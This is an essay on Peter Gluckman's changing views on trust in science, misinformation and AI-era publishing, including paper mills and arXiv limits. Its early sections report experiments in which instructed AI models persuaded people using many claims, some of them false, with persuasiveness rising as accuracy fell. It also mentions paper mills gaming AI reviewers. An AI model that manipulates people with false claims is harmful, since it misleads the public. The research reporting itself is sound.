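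Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether conversations with AI models change people's political views. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

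Talking to the AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word AI-written message. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

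The result on personalisation supports Simon, Altay and Mercier and counts against a prediction by Platow and colleagues, who expect AI to make misinformation more precise by aiming it at people's individual fears and ideologies. It counts less against Gluckman and Sridhar, who worry about assistants that choose which stories a person sees, which is different from tailoring an argument about one issue. Nobody in these experiments used a personalised news assistant for months, so the claim about personalised truths remains untested.

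More worryingly, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With its help, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so a propagandist would not need access to the most advanced systems.

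Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In one, AI systems competed against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes, but the AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

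The AI seems to have won mostly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

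Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them re-rated the issues. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Two points is not negligible after a single conversation, typically of 14 minutes, and someone who consults an assistant every day would hear its claims many times. But the participants were paid volunteers, and the experiments measured opinions on policy, which can change without anyone adopting a false belief.

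Conversation can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories, and other research in which it persuaded people to adopt them. In their own experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. If listeners cannot screen out the false claims, accuracy depends mainly on the people who build and instruct the models. The limited scope of Gluckman and Sridhar's oversight proposal then looks like a mistake, because a private news assistant needs an outside check at least as much as a government system does.

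Such checks are feasible, which makes the circular problem less severe. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used AI and professional human fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims, and the two agreed closely on how many checkable claims a conversation contained. Researchers can therefore use AI to gather evidence about AI, as long as people test the method. The study also suggests that Gluckman was too sweeping in May 2026, when he and Salvatore Aricò, the chief executive of the International Science Council, wrote that much AI output presented as knowledge is "opinion uncorroborated by evidence". A lot of that output consists of claims that people can check. It is harder to get a distrustful public to accept the results, and more fact-checking will not solve that problem.

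The effect of misinformation on trust is harder to establish than its effect on opinions. Platow and colleagues describe a cycle in which inequality, exclusion and poor education leave people more open to misinformation, which deepens the divisions that made them vulnerable. They also report decades of research showing that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard repeatedly, even if they know it is false. In one chapter they call the evidence that misinformation damages trust "remarkably consistent", but in their conclusion they say that misinformation can amplify distrust and that "the evidence for direct causal links remains unclear". The conclusion is easier to defend because, in a cycle like theirs, a survey that finds distrust and misinformation together cannot show which came first.

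Gluckman's claims have become more cautious too. In 2021 he called social media perhaps the biggest single factor in the loss of trust, and in 2025 he and Sridhar described the new information environment, with its disinformation and targeted AI content, as a real threat to democracy. In Tokyo in July 2026, Gluckman said that "it remains uncertain how effective disinformation is" and that its effect is hard to measure. He thought much of it probably reinforces existing biases, and that it is more likely to spread general distrust and polarisation than to have a more specific effect.

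Gluckman's argument is close to what Simon, Altay and Mercier argued about false stories that circulate online, and he is probably right about those stories. It fits conversational AI less well. Nearly half of the people who began on the opposite side to the AI had changed sides by the end of the conversation, so the AI did more than reinforce what they already thought, even though most of the change did not last.

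## Keeping science itself trustworthy, 2023 to 2026

While Gluckman was asking how the public should judge AI, he also returned to his first subject, the conduct of scientists. In 2023 he distinguished science from science systems. He defines science by its principles, as a way of knowing in which explanations must rest on observation, experiment and logic, and other experts must be able to challenge them. Science systems are the institutions that fund, teach, publish and use science. Gluckman argues in *Science and science systems* that it is hard to build trust in science while people confuse the two.

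The distinction lets him defend science while criticising the institutions that produce it, and it fits what seems to bother many doubters. According to Wellcome's *Expert perspectives*, more than a third of Britons think funders' interests shape research agendas and conclusions in some way. A significant minority think science has become too close to political causes or government decisions. Someone can hold either view without doubting that experiments are a good way to learn about the world.

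Science is hard to separate from the science system. In his 2024 talk in Ispra, Italy, Gluckman said that a claim does not count as science unless expert peers have assessed it. Journals and funding bodies, which are part of the science system, organise much of that assessment. If they do it badly enough, readers can no longer tell which claims count as science by his definition.

### From Ispra to Tokyo

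Gluckman opened a workshop on trust at Ispra with a list of eight factors. He began with whether scientists produce reliable knowledge and how they communicate it. He thought they used too much hyperbole and expressed too little doubt. He then covered how the public perceives science, the biases people start from, and the general loss of trust in institutions. He also discussed people who attack science, some to protect an industry and others seemingly for entertainment. Dairy producers, for example, used fake science and friendly politicians against margarine. He ended with the harm that science has done, from thalidomide to the engines that caused climate change.

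Gluckman passed quickly over the first factor, the production of knowledge, saying that it was "not our prime focus today" and that institutions worked hard to prevent misconduct. In Tokyo in July 2026, he spent about half his address on knowledge production and called the state of scientific publishing "intolerable".

Gluckman gradually put more emphasis on problems within science. *Honouring science's principles in a troubled world* (Gluckman, 2025), a lecture in Norway, covered fraud and the pressure to publish in a few sentences and discussed populism, inequality and social media at greater length. In April 2026, in *Repositioning science within an uncertain and fractured world* (Gluckman, 2026), he told the Academy of Sciences of Moldova that science's contribution to a better future "starts with cleaning up our own act" and that AI had "enormously advanced fraud and bad science".

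As New Zealand's Chief Science Advisor, Gluckman had already urged scientists to protect trust by reflecting on their core processes. He mostly asked individual scientists to behave well then, whereas in 2026 he asked whether the institutions around them reward bad behaviour.

The Ispra and Tokyo talks also differ on public trust in science. At Ispra, Gluckman said the number of people who distrust science was growing, and that trust in science, though higher than trust in other elite institutions, had followed the same general decline. In Tokyo, he said surveys suggested "no fundamental crisis" and contrasted science with institutions that had lost trust.

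In both talks, Gluckman said that science does well compared with other institutions and that a minority of distrusters has more influence than its size suggests. His two accounts of the trend are hard to reconcile. A growing minority is compatible with high average trust, but if trust in science had fallen along with trust in everything else, the contrast he drew in Tokyo would make little sense. He gave no figures in either talk. About three weeks after Tokyo he published an article in Nature, and Koi Tū's summary of it, *Science must reinforce its social contract*, again lists declining trust among the pressures on science.

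### What the surveys can show

In Tokyo, Gluckman relied on *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025). They asked 71,922 people twelve questions about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62, with country averages from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt. *How science can keep public trust in an age of doubt*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, quotes their conclusion that there is "no widespread lack of trust in scientists". This supports Gluckman's claim that there is no crisis, but gives less support to his statement that trust is "very high", since 3.62 is not far above the midpoint of 3.

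Cologna and colleagues ran their survey between November 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, so many respondents had probably never used a chatbot, and few can have heard of AI-written papers. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about how generative AI has affected trust. Because it was done only once, it also can't show whether trust is rising or falling.

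Repeated surveys are better for measuring changes in trust. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in April 2020 that 87% of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. By October 2023 the figure was 73%. In January 2026 Pew reported 77%, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. When Gluckman spoke at Ispra, there was good evidence that distrust had grown in at least one country. By the time he spoke in Tokyo, the fall in confidence had stopped, and three years of chatbot use had not started another.

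A general question about trust in science can also miss people who distrust it only on some issues. Gluckman cites Roderik Rekker's 2025 study of ten European countries, *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, for this pattern.

Surveys also measure how much the public trusts science, which doesn't show whether science deserves that trust. Few people follow what happens in scientific journals, so the danger by 2026 was that public trust would hold up for years while the journals got worse.

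### Who checks the scientists

Gluckman's Tokyo argument starts with other institutions, which he says look more trustworthy when somebody outside them enforces their rules. Democracies use independent courts, a formal opposition and inspectors general to watch those in power. In aviation, independent regulators audit manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers. If something goes wrong, there is a formal investigation, and anyone who broke the rules may face penalties.

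Public science has little outside oversight. Scientists review each other's papers, run their own studies and sit on the committees that award grants. Medicine has a long tradition of ethical review, but practice varies much more in the social and environmental sciences. The system depends on epistemic trust between colleagues, and the public sees little of how it works.

This argument does not explain well why people trust an institution. Governments face courts, oppositions and elections, yet by Gluckman's own account people trust them less than they trust scientists, who face almost none of these checks. His aviation example has a similar problem, because the parts of flying that he says passengers trust least, baggage handling and punctuality, are the ones they check themselves. Checks expose failures as well as preventing them, so outside checks might at first make people trust science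 less, even though they would probably make it more trustworthy.

### More papers than anyone can read

Most of the strains that Gluckman describes begin with bibliometrics, or judging scientists by counting their papers and citations. This rewards people who publish too early and creates customers for predatory journals, which charge authors a fee without genuinely reviewing their work, and for paper mills, which write papers and get them published for money. Generative AI has made plausible papers very easy to write, but reading them carefully is still slow, so reviewers fall behind and bad papers get through more easily.

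Paper mills were growing long before ChatGPT. Reese Richardson and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the whole scientific literature took about 15 years to double. This supports Gluckman's view that the incentives are the underlying problem and that AI has made it worse.

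In Tokyo he said that the number of AI-generated papers submitted was growing exponentially. The best recent figures come from arXiv, an online archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions had still risen by about 4% in October, to 42,152, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years.

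These totals show that the people who screen papers have about twice as many to deal with. They do not show how many of the papers are bad, and they include work by honest researchers who use AI to write faster or do more research. The October figure also suggests that much of the growth comes from many people who submit one or two papers each, since the limit does not affect them. A limit on quantity also treats careful and careless researchers the same if they submit the same number of papers.

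Grant committees have the same difficulty. Gluckman says academics now use AI to generate so many applications that "the system cannot cope". The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the world's biomedical research, had already set a limit in 2025. It allowed each lead researcher six applications a year after finding that one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

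Exaggeration is an older fault, and Gluckman still blames university press offices and scientists who enjoy publicity. In Moldova he also blamed funders, who demand that research have an impact even though a single piece of work very seldom changes anything. Scientists can also mislead people without boasting. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Trust isn’t given, it’s earned* describes how the physicist Donna Strickland met someone who believed that scientists had promised a practical quantum computer within 20 years and had failed to deliver it. Researchers often mean such figures as loose estimates, which other people mistake for deadlines.

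### Gluckman's remedies

His most concrete proposal is a "trust marker" for journals that meet criteria for trustworthy practice, which the ISC and scientific publishers are trying to agree on. The marker would help readers who can't tell a genuine journal from a predatory one. It would have more effect if universities and funders stopped counting papers in journals without it.

Markers would be less useful against paper mills, which also target respectable journals. Gluckman said in Moldova that very suspect submissions were overwhelming the major publishers. The scheme also falls short of the standard he takes from aviation, because publishers would help write the rules others use to judge them, and many publishers earn a fee for each paper. Honest small journals in poorer countries might fail to meet the markers because they lack staff. That would add to the resentment between richer and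 poorer countries that he wants scientists to address.

Gluckman also wants scientists to have broader training. He says most have no formal training in ethics, the philosophy of science or how science interacts with society and policy. Training in these subjects might well help an honest researcher who overstates her results without noticing. But someone who buys a paper from a mill already knows that doing so is wrong, and does it because the paper will count towards a job. Incentives therefore matter more than training, and Gluckman has less to offer on them. He says that changing them is very complex and that a collective approach is "well overdue".

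His advice to admit uncertainty has wide support. Bennett School's *How to get science back into policymaking* (2025) reports that Michael Kenny and Diane Coyle, in a comment for Nature, also blamed distrust partly on scientists who fail to acknowledge uncertainty and values. Gluckman goes further and says that "humility breeds trust". The evidence for that is weaker. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Admitting uncertainty slightly reduced trust in the figures and in their source, mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of numbers. Scientists seem to lose little trust by being candid, but these experiments do not show that they gain any. The better argument for candour is that conclusions change, as they did over masks during the pandemic,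 and scientists who claimed to be certain have more to explain when that happens.

Gluckman mostly raises questions about new norms for an age of AI, and he concedes there is "little in the way of a framework". Researchers will need rules on consent and access to data. He thinks peer review will inevitably involve AI, which might identify what is new in a paper and find weaknesses in its methods, but he says nobody has yet demonstrated its value. One risk is that a paper mill could run its drafts through the same AI reviewer and revise them until they passed.

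### Self-government and its limits

Gluckman does not propose a regulator for science, although the comparison with aviation seems to call for one. The heading of that part of the Tokyo address refers to "the essential value of self-regulation". In *Modern science*, published the same day, he warns that social and political pressures might undermine science's self-governance. He wants the scientific community to rethink how it governs itself.

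Gluckman has good reason to be careful about regulating science. An aviation regulator shares the passengers' interest in a safe landing, but a government may want an inconvenient finding suppressed. Politicians would probably appoint a science regulator, and Gluckman accuses some politicians of calling science untrustworthy whenever it doesn't suit them. However, the present incentives took hold while scientists were governing themselves. In Moldova he said that scientists' own culture, institutions and egos often stood in the way of reform, and he does not explain why scientists would govern themselves better now.

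Gluckman's distinction between science and science systems suggests a solution he does not pursue, in which outsiders check how institutions behave without ruling on what is true. They could check whether the data exist, whether the reviewers were real people and whether the authors declared their interests. Sweden did something like this in 2020, when it moved investigations of serious research misconduct from universities to a national board. Such a board can decide whether a scientist invented her results without deciding whether the climate is warming. A hostile government could still press for investigations only of scientists whose findings it disliked, but an independent board with published procedures would make that harder.

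In *Modern science*, Gluckman says that extended peer review, a gentler outside check in which people from beyond the research community help to assess the work, may be key to keeping society's support. It could show scientists that they were asking the wrong question or that a community would never accept the answer, but it would do little to stop paper mills.

### Private AI and the social contract

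None of these reforms would apply to the companies that build AI. Gluckman writes in *Modern science* that private firms are developing AI "in a rather unconstrained manner", faster than society is comfortable with. He thinks this may test the social contract between science and society even more than genetic modification did. In the Nature article he describes that contract as an exchange in which the public supports science and science demonstrates its value to society. He said in Moldova that European disputes over genetically modified crops still limit the use of genomic science 30 years later.

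Gluckman's argument depends on people holding science responsible for what companies do. That is plausible, since few people outside universities separate science from the technology it makes possible, and companies now do a good deal of basic science. His usual example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which changed several fields of biology in a few years. A university biologist could follow every norm he proposes and still lose public support over a chatbot she had nothing to do with. Scientists might also share the credit if AI they had no part in building helped to produce better medicines.

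Gluckman has become less hopeful about restraining the companies. In Moldova he said they had been "impervious to effective ethical regulation", both globally and regionally. He mentioned the work behind the ISC's checklist, which he had launched two years earlier, but said the United States, Europe and China had taken very different approaches.

In October 2026, days before he handed over the presidency, Gluckman opened the ISC's meeting in Beijing. China Daily's *Science seen as key to tackling global challenges* (2026) reports that it attracted more than 1,200 delegates. The remarks that Dai (2026) reports in *以科学为舟赴美好未来* were mostly about pressures from outside science. Gluckman regretted that enthusiasm for the 2015 global agreements was fading, that short-term thinking was displacing long-term thinking, and that basic science, social science and the humanities were losing resources.

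The declaration from the meeting is closer to his Tokyo address. It includes commitments to develop AI responsibly and to strengthen science's ties with society through trust and public participation, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *中外科学界代表发布《北京科学宣言》* (2026). Zuo (2026), who took part in the consultation on the text, writes in *《北京科学宣言》* that the declaration lists research integrity, the reliability of knowledge and public trust among the things AI puts at risk. Zuo also describes scientists at the meeting as frank about whether they fully understand what goes on inside large language models.
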